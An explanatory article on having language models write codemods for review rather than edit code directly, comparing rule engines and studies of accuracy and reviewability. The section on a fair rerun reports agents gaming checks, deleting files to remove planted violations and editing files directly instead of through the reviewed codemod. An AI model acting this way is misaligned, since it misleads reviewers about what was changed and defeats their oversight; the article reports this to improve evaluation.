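# Language models that write codemods and migration scripts for review instead of editing code directly

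## What a codemod is and what its reviewer has to check

A codemod is a program that changes source code automatically. Programmers write one when they need to make the same small change throughout a software project's source files, or codebase. For example, a library may have renamed a function that hundreds of files call, or a security team may want to remove a risky one. *Codemods*, part of the manual for LibCST, a Python library for writing such programs, defines a codemod as an automated refactor (a reworking of existing code) that suits a codebase of any size.

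Codemods are older than language models, and for most of their history people wrote them by hand. That takes practice with a special tool, so programmers have made many repetitive changes file by file instead. A large language model can either make the change everywhere it belongs or write a codemod, which people and tools inspect before it runs. The main reason to have it write a codemod is that people expect one rule to be easier and more reliable to review than several hundred separate edits. Whether that is true depends on what the reviewer has to check, and even a one-line rule can go wrong in several ways at once.

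### Diffs, patterns and trees

A diff lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each new one. In code review, one programmer usually proposes a diff, and another reads it and approves it or objects.

The simplest kind of codemod is a transformation rule. It pairs a match pattern, which describes the code to look for, with a rewrite template, which describes the code to put there instead. An engine goes through the codebase and applies the rule wherever the pattern fits. Both halves can contain metavariables, named holes that capture whatever code stands at that point and can reuse it in the replacement. Comby's *The Basics*, the introduction to a search-and-rewrite tool for many programming languages, uses this pattern for a printing command in the language Go:

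`fmt.Println(:[arguments])`

The metavariable `:[arguments]` captures the quoted text on a line that prints "hello world", and the template can then put that text back inside a longer command. Comby matches the other characters literally, except that any run of spaces and line breaks matches any other such run.

Ordinary search-and-replace handles brackets badly. In `foo(bar(x)) + foobar(baz(x))`, simple regular expressions fail to capture the arguments `bar(x)` and `baz(x)`. The Comby pattern `(:[1])` captures both because Comby tracks which brackets match and ignores those inside comments and strings. Many other tools parse the program into an abstract syntax tree (AST), in which each function call, argument or import is a node. The documentation for Node.js's codemods gives the usual sequence: parse the source into a tree, search the tree for a pattern, replace the matching nodes, and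 turn the tree back into source text. Searching a tree can also distinguish a real call from the same text in a comment or string, as ast-grep's *Pattern Syntax* guide shows with a pattern for `console.log`.

An engine can usually do a dry run, which lists the matches and the proposed diffs without changing any files. Comby's *API Reference* describes one option that prints only the matches, with their positions and the captured code, and another that prints the resulting diff. LibCST's command-line tool can also produce a diff instead of changing files. Someone reviewing a rule can therefore still read as many of the diffs as they choose.

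A migration file is similar to a codemod, but it changes a database. It is a versioned script, usually in SQL, that moves the database from one schema (its layout of tables and columns) to the next. As with a codemod, a model can write it and a person can read it before it runs, but it may act on live data, and restoring the old version of the script does not recover that data.

### Two workflows

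Suppose a change belongs at n places, each in its own file. In the first workflow, the model edits the source files directly. It searches for the places, opens the files one after another and writes the new code with the surrounding lines in its input. The project's tests run, and a reviewer receives n diffs. Each diff is small and concrete, showing the old line, the new line and the neighbouring code. But approving one diff gives limited assurance about the next, because the model composed each edit separately. Places the model never found do not appear in any diff.

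In the second workflow, the model receives a description of the change, or a few examples of code before and after it, and writes one rule. A reviewer reads the rule, tries it on small test cases, then does a dry run on the whole codebase and compares the matches with the intended change. If they differ, the reviewer or the model corrects the rule rather than individual files, and the reviewer repeats the dry run. Once the matches are correct, the engine applies the rule everywhere it matches, without using the model.

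Allain, Blot and colleagues (2026), in *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs*, argue for the second workflow using a change to Java code that replaces an explicit check for a missing value with a more compact form. A large project may need this change hundreds or thousands of times. If a model makes each edit, every occurrence takes time, uses tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) and gives the model another chance to hallucinate. A rule has to be generated only once, and the engine then applies it to every occurrence. This argument is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. They compare models and rule languages with one another, and with an older algorithm for inferring rules, but include no condition in which the same models edit the code directly.

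They also point out that a model's output can vary from run to run even at temperature 0, the setting meant to suppress random variation. This variation affects every edit in the first workflow, but in the second it affects only the rule, which the model writes before the review.

### How much the reader of a rule must understand

"One rule" can mean two lines or several hundred, and the effort of reading it grows accordingly.

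The simplest kind of codemod is a declarative pattern, which describes the code to find and its replacement and leaves the searching to the engine. Comby and ast-grep work this way, as does Semgrep, a code scanner whose rules can include a fix. The reviewer can read the old and new forms side by side, but similar-looking patterns have different meanings in different engines. According to Comby's *Syntax Reference*, a plain hole between brackets matches everything in that group, including line breaks. In ast-grep, an ordinary metavariable matches exactly one node of the tree, so `console.log($X)` does not match a call with two arguments, and a pattern needs the separate form `$$$` to capture several. According to Comby's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Comby builds no syntax tree and recognises language constructs less precisely than Semgrep does. However, it accepts code fragments that Semgrep's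 stricter parsers may reject.

Some changes need more than one pattern because one edit makes others necessary. Sonar, a code-analysis company, gives an example in its account of PolyglotPiranha, a tool from a 2024 research paper. The task is to delete a function with a certain annotation and replace each call to it with `true`. The first search finds the function and its name, `isLocEnabled`. A second search uses that name to find the calls. Replacing them leaves expressions such as `true || x > 0`, which need simplifying, but only where calls were replaced, because cleaning up the whole codebase would make unrequested changes. Sonar counts six interdependent steps.

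PolyglotPiranha expresses such a task as a graph. Each node is a small declarative rule. An edge from rule A to rule B means that after A matches, B runs and receives the code that A captured. A label on the edge sets the scope B searches, such as the whole codebase, one class or one expression. A reviewer can still read each rule by itself, but also has to follow the order in which the rules run, the names passed along the edges and the scopes. If an edge's scope is too wide, a correct clean-up rule can edit unrelated code.

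The most demanding kind is a full program that walks through the syntax tree and decides in ordinary code what to change. Programmers write these with jscodeshift for JavaScript, with LibCST for Python, or as imperative recipes in OpenRewrite, a framework best known for Java. One Node.js example replaces the old function `util.types.isNativeError` with a newer one. It first checks how each file imports the library, uses that to determine whether the file calls the function as `util.types.isNativeError`, `types.isNativeError` or `isNativeError`, and then searches for the calls, which no single literal pattern can do. Sonar says that writing these programs takes deep knowledge of the tool and of the language's internals. The reviewer needs much of the same knowledge, and has to follow loops, conditions and helper functions to find out which code the program will change. Reviewing such a program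 is much like reviewing any other software, and the claim that it is easier than reading diffs needs more support here than it does for two lines of Comby.

### One line of Comby on 200 calls

An invented example involving PyYAML, a popular Python library that reads the YAML text format used for configuration files and similar data, shows how much a short rule can leave open. According to a notice from PyYAML's maintainers, before version 5.1 an attacker could use a YAML file to make the function `yaml.load` run any Python function, including system commands. Since 5.1, calling `yaml.load` without specifying a loader, the component that turns YAML text into Python objects, has printed a warning and used a more restrictive loader called FullLoader. The copy of version 5.3 in the source code of Fuchsia, a Google operating system, shows this behaviour. New exploits against FullLoader came to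 light in July 2020. A second function, `yaml.safe_load`, accepts only the basic parts of the format and is safe for files from untrusted sources.

Suppose a codebase on PyYAML 5.3 calls the load function in 200 places. Ingy dot Net (2021), in *[ANN] PyYAML-6.0 Released*, announced that version 6.0 requires the caller to name a loader, so on that version the plain calls would fail before any migration. Somebody asks a model to make all 200 calls safe, and the model writes a Comby rule that looks right at a glance, with the pattern `yaml.load(:[x])` and the template `yaml.safe_load(:[x])`.

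| Call before the rule | Places | Call after the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `yaml.load(f)` | 180 | `yaml.safe_load(f)` | Works, unless the file relies on custom tags |
| `yaml.load(f, Loader=yaml.FullLoader)` | 12 | `yaml.safe_load(f, Loader=yaml.FullLoader)` | Raises an error |
| `load(f)`, after `from yaml import load` | 8 | `load(f)` | Unchanged, still the old function |

The 12 calls in the middle row are examples of over-matching, where a pattern is so broad that the rule changes code it should have left alone or changes it wrongly. The hole captures everything between the brackets, including the Loader argument, and the rule copies it all into the new call. But `safe_load` accepts only one argument, both in version 5.3 and in the 6.0.2 source on Searchfox, a code-browsing site, so Python raises a `TypeError` when the program reaches the line. A syntax check still passes because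 the line is grammatical Python, and the project's tests reveal the fault only if one of them executes that call. Some of the 12 calls may already have named SafeLoader, in which case they were safe before the change.

The 8 calls in the last row are examples of under-matching, where the rule misses code that it should have changed. Comby looks for the characters `yaml.load`, which don't appear in these calls because the programmer imported the function under its short name. Importing it this way is not unusual. Datadog's *yaml-load*, a security rule for the same function, includes this import in its first example of code to flag.

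The rule can break a program even at the 180 plain calls, where it does what its author intended. A YAML file can label a value with a tag, and a program can define its own tags with PyYAML's `add_constructor` function. Unless the programmer names a loader, PyYAML registers the new tag with three loaders, and SafeLoader is not among them. A configuration file with such a tag therefore loads before the change and stops the program with an error after it. PyYAML's maintainers declined to make the same change for all users. A 2017 security report seemed to suggest that `load` should behave like `safe_load` by default, and they judged this not feasible because `safe_load` handles only a subset of YAML and a great deal of software depended on the rest.

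Better rules exist, but each requires a decision. Comby's *Advanced Usage* describes conditions that a programmer can attach to a pattern, such as discarding a match when the captured text has a certain form. Such a condition could exclude the 12 calls with a loader, but any that name an unsafe loader would stay unsafe until a second rule fixed them. In ast-grep, the nearly identical pattern `yaml.load($X)` already skips the 12 because they have two arguments, but it still misses the 8. Pixee's production codemod for the same problem keeps the function name and writes `Loader=yaml.SafeLoader` into the call. In its published example, it replaces an unsafe loader that the caller had passed, which avoids the `TypeError`. Files with custom tags would still fail, because `safe_load` uses the same loader.

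### Four questions for the reviewer

The example yields four questions, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

A dry run is the natural way to check whether a rule matches too much, because its output includes every wrong match. The reviewer still has to find them, and a small sample can miss them when, as here, only 12 of the 192 proposed changes are bad. Reading the pattern also helps. Allain and colleagues give an example of an ast-grep rule that converts the input of a data-processing step to a different number format. Its identifier, `cast-affinity-float32`, suggests one particular case, but its pattern matches any assignment from a one-argument call to a method named `fit_transform`, on any object.

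The reviewer must also check whether the rule matches too little. The dry run doesn't help here, because the 8 missed calls don't appear in it. The reviewer needs a second search that doesn't depend on the rule, such as a list of all files that import PyYAML, to compare with the files the rule matched. A Comby rule from the same paper has the variable name `scaled_x_test` in its pattern, so it will work on the example it came from and very little else. Allain and colleagues found that models write some rules that are too general and others that are too specific, and that examples alone do not always show how general a rule should be. They recommend the technique for semi-automated workflows with a person in the loop, not for unsupervised refactoring.

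The reviewer has to check that the template produces the right replacement where the pattern has matched correctly. A mistake in the template spoils every match, but correcting it once repairs them all. Test cases are useful, and published rules often include them. Semgrep's *python.lang.security.deserialization.avoid-pyyaml-load.avoid-pyyaml-load* comes with eight pieces of code that it must flag and eight that it must not. Its fix changes the text `unsafe_load` to `safe_load`, which repairs what the first of its seven patterns finds. The other six patterns look for unsafe loaders passed as arguments, where the fix has no text to replace, so a programmer has to make the change by hand.

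The reviewer has to check whether correctness depends on context outside the pattern. In the YAML example, it depends on tags that another file may register and on the contents of data files that are not source code. It can also depend on the library's version, which the call does not show. Semgrep's *Fully loaded* notes that three scanners, including Semgrep, reported calls to `yaml.load` without SafeLoader as dangerous although PyYAML had begun to fix the function in version 5.1. The Comby rule would also rewrite `yaml.load(...)` on objects from a different library, ruamel.yaml, which programmers also like to name `yaml`.

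Semgrep's rule explicitly excludes ruamel.yaml, and two of its test cases cover that library. But both tests use a plain call without a loader, which none of the seven patterns matches, so they would pass even if somebody deleted the exclusion, and a reviewer can't rely on them to show that it works. A full program over the tree can take some of the missing context into account, as the Node.js codemod does with imports, but it gives the reviewer more to read and still has no access to a customer's configuration file.

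The reviewer still has to answer all four questions when the engine is deterministic. A deterministic engine gives the same result every time it runs the same rule on the same code, so the dry run that a reviewer approved accurately previews the real run, as long as neither the rule nor the code has changed in between. But the rule can still be wrong, and the Comby rule breaks the same 12 calls every time it runs. A model that edited the 200 places directly would have the import lines and the Loader arguments in its context and might get all 20 awkward calls right. It might also get one of the 180 easy ones wrong, and the reviewer would have no rule to read to find out which.

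## Meta's comparison of written transforms with direct rewriting

The earliest direct comparison between having a model write codemods and having it edit the code itself appears to come from Meta. In *Don’t Transform the Code, Code the Transforms*, Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2024) had a model make 16 kinds of change to small Python programs in both ways. The codemods were right more often, with a precision of 0.95 against 0.60 for the direct edits. But the comparison was uneven, because the model could run and repair its codemods before the test and had only one try at each direct edit.

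Cummins presented the work at the Machine Learning for Systems workshop at NeurIPS. The model was Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest at the time. Coding agents have improved so much since then that the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The method is still relevant because newer systems use much the same loop. People also still repeat the original claim that codemods written by a model are easy to inspect.

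### The generate, run and repair loop

Cummins and colleagues use "transform" to mean a codemod written as a full program, which is the most demanding kind. Their transforms are in Python, and the model writes each one in a seven-step loop.

The loop starts with three pairs of programs, each showing the code before and after the change. The model describes the change in words, then refines the description up to 10 times. It then writes the transform from the description, and the system runs the transform on 10 examples with known correct outputs. If the transform fails on any of them, the model analyses the failure and writes a repaired version, which the system runs again, for up to 50 repairs.

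The written description is useful because three examples usually fit several different rules. For instance, if all three replace `n + 0` with `n`, it is unclear whether `0 + n` or `n + 0.0` should change too. A description can specify this before there is any code, and a person can read and correct it.

The model took an average of 1.5 attempts to write a working transform for the arithmetic changes and 11.8 for the optimizations. Without the repair loop, it would often have ended with a broken transform.

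Smaller models needed more attempts than Llama 3.1 405B, but their final transforms were equally good. This suggests that much of the quality control comes from the 10 examples, since a transform that fails any of them goes back for repair whichever model wrote it. The mistakes that survive are the ones that none of the examples reveals. Reviewers should therefore read the transform's code and also check which forms of the old code are missing from the examples.

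The loop also takes a fixed number of model calls however many programs need the change, so it saves calls only if enough of them do. On a rough count, a hard case might take 34 calls: 10 for the description and two for each of about 12 attempts, one to analyse the failure and one to repair it. A model that edits one program per call would use more calls than that for 35 or more programs.

### The scores

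The test set had 480 pairs of programs, with an average of 30 pairs per transformation and 11 lines per program. Cummins and colleagues repeated the experiment 10 times.

| Measure | Written transforms | Direct rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

A changed program counts towards precision only if it matches the expected output exactly. So about 40 of every 100 programs that the direct rewriter changed did not match the expected output, compared with about 5 of every 100 that the transforms changed.

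Recall is used unusually here to count any change to a program that needed one, even if the change was wrong. A rewriter that damaged every program it received would score 1.00. The direct rewriter's perfect recall therefore shows only that it changed every program that needed a change, and is a poor measure of under-matching.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R). For direct rewriting, F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 1.00 / 1.60 = 0.75. Precision is the better measure here because the recall figure includes wrong changes, which inflates F1 for both methods, and more so for direct rewriting.

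The transforms had perfect precision on 7 of the 16 transformations. If the overall figure gives each transformation equal weight, the other nine had an average precision of about 0.91. Direct rewriting was less precise on all nine.

One case that still went wrong involved a list comprehension with a condition, where the transforms scored 0.82. A list comprehension is Python's one-line way of building a list. A typical change of this kind starts from a loop that goes through `nums`, tests whether `n > 0` and appends `n` to `result`, and replaces it with this line:

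`result = [n for n in nums if n > 0]`

To make the change safely, a transform has to check that `result` was empty before the loop, that the loop does nothing else, and what the condition refers to. If the condition is `n not in result`, the loop removes duplicates because it checks each number against those already added. The one-line version checks each number against the old, empty list, so it keeps all the duplicates. A model that writes a transform from a few examples may never have seen such a loop, whereas a model that rewrites the loop directly can see it. Even so, direct rewriting was not the more precise method in the experiment.

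### Feedback on one side only

The difference of 0.35 in precision has at least two possible causes. A model may write a general rule more reliably than it makes many separate edits. Or the gap may come from feedback, since the transform was allowed up to 50 repairs after running on examples with known answers, while direct rewriting got one pass and no feedback on whether its output was right. The experiment cannot separate these causes. *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (Reyes, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), a later paper on Java codemods, cites the result as showing that transforms beat direct rewriting when the model gets execution feedback.

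Feedback also improves direct edits considerably. In *RefactorAssist*, Cordeiro, Noei and Zou (2026) had a model refactor methods from 10 open-source Java projects. At first, 68.4% of the results passed the projects' unit tests. Simple automatic fixes, such as restoring a deleted import or a missing bracket, raised this to 80.3% without another call to a model. For the remaining failures, the system gave a model the error log, the diff and an explanation of the error, and let it try again up to 10 times, which raised the pass rate to 93.4%. The last figure is somewhat inflated because the same tests were used to guide the repairs and to measure the pass rate.

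Stronger models also benefit from feedback. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 violations of project rules in 25 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) and asked Claude agents to fix them. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a repair that compiled and kept the feature in 45% of runs when working alone, and in 93% when an external checker showed where each violation was and what a repair should achieve. Wynter's company sells the checker, and the agents working alone could not compile the code or run its tests. The checker's feedback also included rules that the agents could not always work out from the code, so some of the gain comes from this information and not from a second try. Even so, an experiment that gives feedback to only one of two methods is likely to favour that method by a wide margin.

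A good defense of Meta's design is that its advantage is partly built into the method. A transform can be tested once on ten examples with known answers, then run unchanged on every other program. Those examples can't be used to test a direct edit to an eleventh program, because nobody has the right answer for that one.

This reply is right about the 10 examples, but real projects offer other kinds of feedback. A compiler and a test suite can check a direct edit without knowing the expected text, and current agents routinely run both. When rewriting directly, the model could also use the 10 examples to refine its written instructions until its one-pass edits were correct on all of them, then use those instructions for the other programs. Until someone tries this, it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the rule and how much to the repairs.

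### Exact matches on eleven-line programs

Exact-match scoring counts a working rewrite as wrong if it names a new variable differently. This may have hurt direct rewriting more than written transforms, because the model writes each edit from scratch, while a transform that has passed the examples applies the same style every time.

Another way to judge a rewrite is to check whether the new program behaves like the old one. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) asked six models to make Python code simpler or faster in one pass, then ran the old and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and compared the outputs. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites behaved differently. On HumanEval, a set of short functions, the share was 22%. The models and tasks differ from Meta's, so the numbers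 are not directly comparable. But since models working in a single pass break even short programs, it is unlikely that Meta's direct rewriter did worse only because its code differed in style from the reference version. Allain and colleagues (2026), who tested rules inferred from real code changes, also found that outputs that don't match the reference version seldom pass the project's tests.

The programs' small size is a bigger problem. The direct rewriter received one program of about 11 lines at a time, so it never had to search a codebase for the places to change. The transforms' task was also easier, because such short programs seldom depend on a configuration file, a tag registered in another file or an unusual import, the things that broke the YAML rule.

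Reyes and colleagues tried the same kind of loop on 157 Java library updates, each of which had stopped a real project from compiling. An agent received the broken project, documentation for the new library version and the manual for a tool that changes Java syntax trees. It wrote a transformation, ran it, built the project and tried again if the build failed. They tested four models with two such tools. The best combination, Gemini 3.1 Pro with JavaParser, produced a valid transformation that compiled in 84 cases, and 66 of these (42% of all the updates) repaired the project and passed its tests. Other combinations wrote compilable transformations more often, up to 94.3% of the time, but most of those transformations did not repair the project.

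They then tried 16 of the 66 successful transformations on other projects that the same library update had broken. These repaired 43 of 129 projects. Under-matching caused 72 of the 86 failures. In these, the transformation ran without an error but found nothing to change, because the new project used the library differently from the original. The other 14 failures came from over-matching. For example, one transformation correctly moved a group of annotations to a new package but also moved `@Nullable`, which does not exist there. Each transformation had passed every check in its original project, so the repair loop could not have found either fault.

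### "Easy to inspect"

Cummins and colleagues write that transforms, unlike direct rewrites, are easy to inspect, debug and validate. They measured the accuracy of the output, but they did not time anyone reading a transform or count the faults readers found, so they did not test the claim about inspection.

Their own figures give some reason for doubt. The transforms averaged 34.4 lines, about three times the length of the programs they changed. If a direct edit replaces one line with another, the reviewer reads two lines for each place, and 17 places take about as much reading as one transform. For a change in 200 places, the transform is much shorter than the 400 lines of diffs. But a line of tree-walking code is harder to read than a line of a diff, as an invented transform for the `n + 0` example shows:

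```python
class DropZero(ast.NodeTransformer):
    def visit_BinOp(self, node):
        self.generic_visit(node)
        if (isinstance(node.op, ast.Add)
                and isinstance(node.right, ast.Constant)
                and node.right.value == 0):
            return node.left
        return node
```

The code visits every operation with two operands. If it finds an addition whose right side is the constant 0, it keeps only the left side. Most programmers could work out what the code does, and many would approve it.

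This transform has at least three faults. It misses `0 + n` because it looks only at the right side. It also changes `n + 0.0`, because Python treats 0.0 and 0 as equal, so if `n` is the integer 3, the result becomes 3 instead of 3.0. And in NumPy, a library for numerical work, `a + 0` makes a copy of the array `a`. The transform removes that copy, so code that modifies the new array also modifies the old one. A reviewer who knows Python well can find the first two faults by reading the transform carefully. To find the third, they have to know how the codebase uses arrays, and a diff showing `b = a + 0` next to the lines that modify `b` might make it easier to notice. The average transform in Meta's experiment was more than four times as long as this one.

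Python's `ast` module, which Meta's transforms use, also discards comments and the original layout when it builds the syntax tree. This makes little difference in a test on small programs. In a real codebase, turning the tree back into text would delete the comments from every file the transform changed, unless the model used a library such as LibCST, which keeps them.

Companies that sell codemod tools make the same claim about review. Codegen describes how Devin, a coding agent, can write a codemod, run it and fix it using the results of tests and linters (programs that check code for common mistakes). Codegen says that reviewing the codemod is easy and much better than checking hundreds of separate edits by hand, but gives no measurements.

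### Codemod's account of its own generator

The vendor Codemod has published accuracy figures for its own product, Codemod AI, which uses a similar loop. The user supplies one piece of code before and after the change, and the model writes a codemod for the JavaScript tool jscodeshift. The system then compiles the codemod, runs it and compares its output with the wanted code. It looks up any errors in a collection of notes that lists jscodeshift's actual functions and common mistakes, then passes the errors, the comparison and the relevant notes back to the model.

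Codemod tested the system on 170 pairs of examples from its public registry. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced a correct codemod in 45.29% of cases when given one attempt and a prompt written by experts. In another 24.71%, the compiler found an error, often a call to a property that jscodeshift doesn't have. In 11.76%, the codemod crashed when it ran. The remaining 18.24% ran without an error but made the wrong change.

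| Rounds of refinement | Correct codemods |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45.29% |
| 1 | 58.82% |
| 2 | 61.76% |
| 3 | 75.29% |

A fourth round added only 0.59 percentage points, which is one more codemod out of 170.

These results agree with Meta's on the value of running and repairing. But Codemod judged whether each codemod was correct using the same pair of examples that the model had used to write it, so a codemod that recognised only the variable names in that pair would pass. Codemod acknowledges that using one pair could produce codemods that do not generalise. In a follow-up from Codemod, the system accepts several pairs, because real users supply more than one to cover unusual cases. Meta's test was better in this respect, with an average of 30 programs for each transformation. Codemod reports no test of direct editing, so its results do not show which method is more accurate.

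### A fair rerun with current agents

A new comparison would give the same agent the same budget whether it was editing files or writing a codemod, and would let it search the codebase, compile it and run its tests in both cases. A third condition could let the agent refine its instructions on the worked examples before it edited anything. If codemods still did much better, the likely reason would be that writing the change as a rule helps.

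Direct editing would start from a much better position now than in 2024. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) studied successful patches by 18 current models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports. The study undid each block of changed code separately and reran the tests to see whether the patch needed it. On average, 11% of the blocks in the agents' code were unnecessary, against about 14% in the human developers' patches. On a stricter check, which also compared behaviour with the developer's version, the developers did better by 4.5 percentage points, so the agents were close to the developers on both measures. These patches were single bug fixes, though, and an agent that makes one careful edit may still get careless or stop early when it has to make 200.

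The test would also need large changes in real codebases, including similar-looking code that should stay as it is. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) provides something close to this, with 100 refactorings that developers made across many files. It runs each project's tests to check that the code still works, and uses search patterns to check that the old code is gone and the new code has appeared. The patterns describe the code's structure and ignore most naming and layout, so a correct solution does not have to match the developer's text. With detailed instructions, the best agent reached 69.6% on a score that combines the tests and the patterns. An experimenter could remove the tasks where the change differs too much from place to place for any rule to cover it, then give the rest to agents that write codemods.

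The scoring would have to guard against shortcuts in both conditions. In Wynter's study, Claude Fable 5.1 working alone removed the planted violation in 44 of 125 runs by deleting or emptying a file that the pull request had added, or by undoing a rename. A check that looked only for the violation would have counted these as repairs. Reyes and colleagues found that some agents that were supposed to write codemods loaded the syntax-tree library but then replaced plain text, and others edited the project's files directly. They therefore reran each transformation on its original project, without the agent, to make sure that the transformation alone was enough. Meta's claim depends on the same check, because a reviewer who approves a codemod has not reviewed any changes the agent made by hand.

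A full comparison would have to measure human review as well as accuracy. Experimenters would give reviewers either the codemod with its dry run or the complete set of diffs, with the same known faults in both, and record how long they took and how many faults they found. Meta's experiment did not test this, though the studies of human review discussed in a later section address parts of the question. It matters even at a precision of 0.95, because about 10 of every 200 changes would be wrong and somebody would have to find them.

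## Rules inferred from real code changes in Comby, ast-grep and GritQL

In Meta's experiment, the model wrote full programs, with several worked examples and up to 50 repairs for each. Allain and colleagues asked for much smaller codemods. They showed a model one change that a developer had made in a real project and gave it one attempt to write transformation rules for that change. Most of the rules from GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, ran without an error, but far fewer reproduced the developer's change (11.8% to 67.5%, depending on the kind of change and the rule language).

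### One diff in, one rule out

Allain and colleagues compared GPT-5.4, a commercial OpenAI model; GPT-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download; and Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model suited to local use. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.4 with stronger models, so current scores would probably be higher.

The rule languages were Comby, ast-grep and GritQL, the SQL-like query language of the code-rewriting tool Grit. These languages are rare in models' training data, so each prompt also contained eight sample rules. For ast-grep and GritQL, the samples were fixed and came from the official documentation. For Comby, the study also tried retrieving the eight most relevant samples for each change from a collection of over 1,700 rules. The collection came from a tool, described in *MELT* (Ramos, Manquinho and colleagues, 2023), that extracts Comby rules from pull requests to popular Python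 libraries.

The 2,207 changes came from six collections of human edits. Two contain small edits: 43 corrections to Python code that misused a data-science library, and 528 Java bug fixes that each changed one statement (ManySStuBs4J). Defects4J (427 Java changes) and BugsInPy (559 Python changes) contain bug fixes that can affect a whole function. PyMigBench has 605 cases in which a Python project replaced one library with another, often changing several statements. JMigBench has 45 Java methods that developers updated from Java 8 to Java 11. The paper's accuracy table gives different sample sizes for two collections, 493 for BugsInPy and 661 for PyMigBench. The 493 must be a mistake, because another table lists 504 attempted repairs on BugsInPy for a single model and language.

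Allain and colleagues scored each rule by running it on the old code and comparing the output with the developer's new code. This is an easier test than Meta's, which used programs the model had not seen, because here the diff in the prompt already contains the answer. A model could copy all of the old code into the pattern and all of the new code into the template, and its rule would score perfectly even if it never matched anything else. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well a model can express a known change in a rule language, but not whether the rule would work correctly on other code.

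### What each engine can distinguish

The paper's Comby example corrects a common mistake with scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, in which code calls `fit_transform` on test data instead of `transform`. `fit_transform` measures properties of the data, such as its average and spread, and rescales the data by them, while `transform` rescales using earlier measurements. Calling `fit_transform` on test data is a mistake because the test data then influences its own rescaling.

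The rule has this pattern:

`scaled_x_test=:[obj].fit_transform(:[arg])`

The template changes only the name of the method:

`scaled_x_test=:[obj].transform(:[arg])`

The hole `:[obj]` can capture a variable, a function call or a longer expression, and Comby can't distinguish these by their role in the program. Spacing can matter too, because Comby allows whitespace to vary only where the pattern contains some. This pattern has none before the equals sign, so it should not match the same statement in the usual Python layout, `scaled_x_test = ...`.

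The ast-grep example converts the input of `fit_transform` to 32-bit numbers. It matches assignments of this form:

`$LHS = $OBJ.fit_transform($ARG)`

The replacement is the same line with a conversion added to the argument:

`$LHS = $OBJ.fit_transform($ARG.astype(np.float32))`

Because ast-grep parses both the pattern and the code, spacing around the equals sign makes no difference, but the pattern itself must be valid code. The rule skips `fit_transform(X, y)`, which passes labels along with the data, because `$ARG` stands for exactly one argument. ast-grep works only with syntax, a weakness its author admits in ast-grep's *Comparison With Other Frameworks*, so the rule cannot check that `$OBJ` is a scikit-learn object or that the file has imported NumPy as `np`. Without that import, the new line raises an error.

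The GritQL example removes an unwanted argument from a call inside a test. The old call has this form:

`assert_array_equal($obj.predict($X, $y), $expected)`

The rule replaces it with a call that lacks the argument `$y`:

`assert_array_equal($obj.predict($X), $expected)`

A `where` condition at the end of the rule allows the deletion only if `$y` is `None`. Without it, the rule would also delete arguments that the program needs. GritQL parses code into a tree, as ast-grep does. Grit's documentation describes other conditions, such as `within`, which can restrict a rule to calls inside an error-handling block. Here too, the rule does not check what kind of object `$obj` is.

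Conditions help a reviewer because they put the rule's limits in the rule itself. ast-grep has similar ones, such as `inside` and `has`. However, Allain and colleagues told the models to use only the basic match-and-rewrite features, to make the three languages easier to compare. The GritQL example shows that some rules included conditions anyway, but the study doesn't test how well models can use them to narrow a rule.

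### Rules that run and rules that are right

Rule applicability is the share of rules that the engine accepts and can execute. For GPT-5.4, it ranged from 68.2% (Comby without retrieval on BugsInPy) to 100% (several settings). Most failures were formatting errors. A model would put an explanatory comment in the rule file, leave out the separator between two ast-grep rules, or write a single pattern for two unrelated pieces of code.

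Engines report such errors immediately, so a second attempt would probably fix many of them, but the study did not allow one. Other systems allow repairs. *SemOpt* (2025) describes a generator of Semgrep rules for speeding up code. For each sampled commit, the generator writes five rules from scratch and refines each one in up to seven rounds.

A rule that runs can still be useless. GritQL accepted every rule that Llama wrote for Defects4J, yet only 8.5% of them reproduced the developer's fix. The stricter measure is the AST match, which requires the output to have the same syntax tree as the developer's version. GPT-5.4 achieved these rates:

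| Changes | Pairs | Comby, with retrieval | Comby, without | ast-grep | GritQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python library misuse | 43 | 63.4% | 48.8% | 67.5% | 46.5% |
| One-statement Java fixes (ManySStuBs4J) | 528 | 57.6% | 56.4% | 62.5% | 56.4% |
| Java bug fixes (Defects4J) | 427 | 33.6% | 35.0% | 49.4% | 35.4% |
| Python bug fixes (BugsInPy) | 559 | 11.8% | 28.9% | 54.1% | 33.5% |
| Python library migration (PyMigBench) | 605 | 45.7% | 49.9% | 57.6% | 40.1% |
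| Java 8 to 11 (JMigBench) | 45 | 60.0% | 45.5% | 51.5% | 24.4% |

The text of the paper gives a maximum of 56.0% for Defects4J, but the highest figure in its table is 49.4%.

These rates appear to leave out the rules that failed to run. For example, the 67.5% for ast-grep on library misuse corresponds to 27 of the 40 rules that ran, or 62.8% of all 43. Counting the failed rules on JMigBench lowers ast-grep from 51.5% to 37.8%, well behind Comby with retrieval at 60.0%. With failures included, GPT-5.4's ast-grep rules reproduced about 38% to 63% of the changes, depending on the dataset. Someone who asks for a rule cares about these lower figures, though a rule that fails to run does no damage.

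Allain and colleagues also measured how similar the syntax tree of each rule's output was to that of the developer's version. Almost any rule scores well on this measure when a fix changes one statement, because even a rule that changes nothing leaves the code very similar to the correct version. On the one-statement Java fixes, GPT-5.4's Comby rules with retrieval scored 97.0%. The baseline, an older algorithm, scored 96.3%, although only 3.9% of its outputs matched the developer's version.

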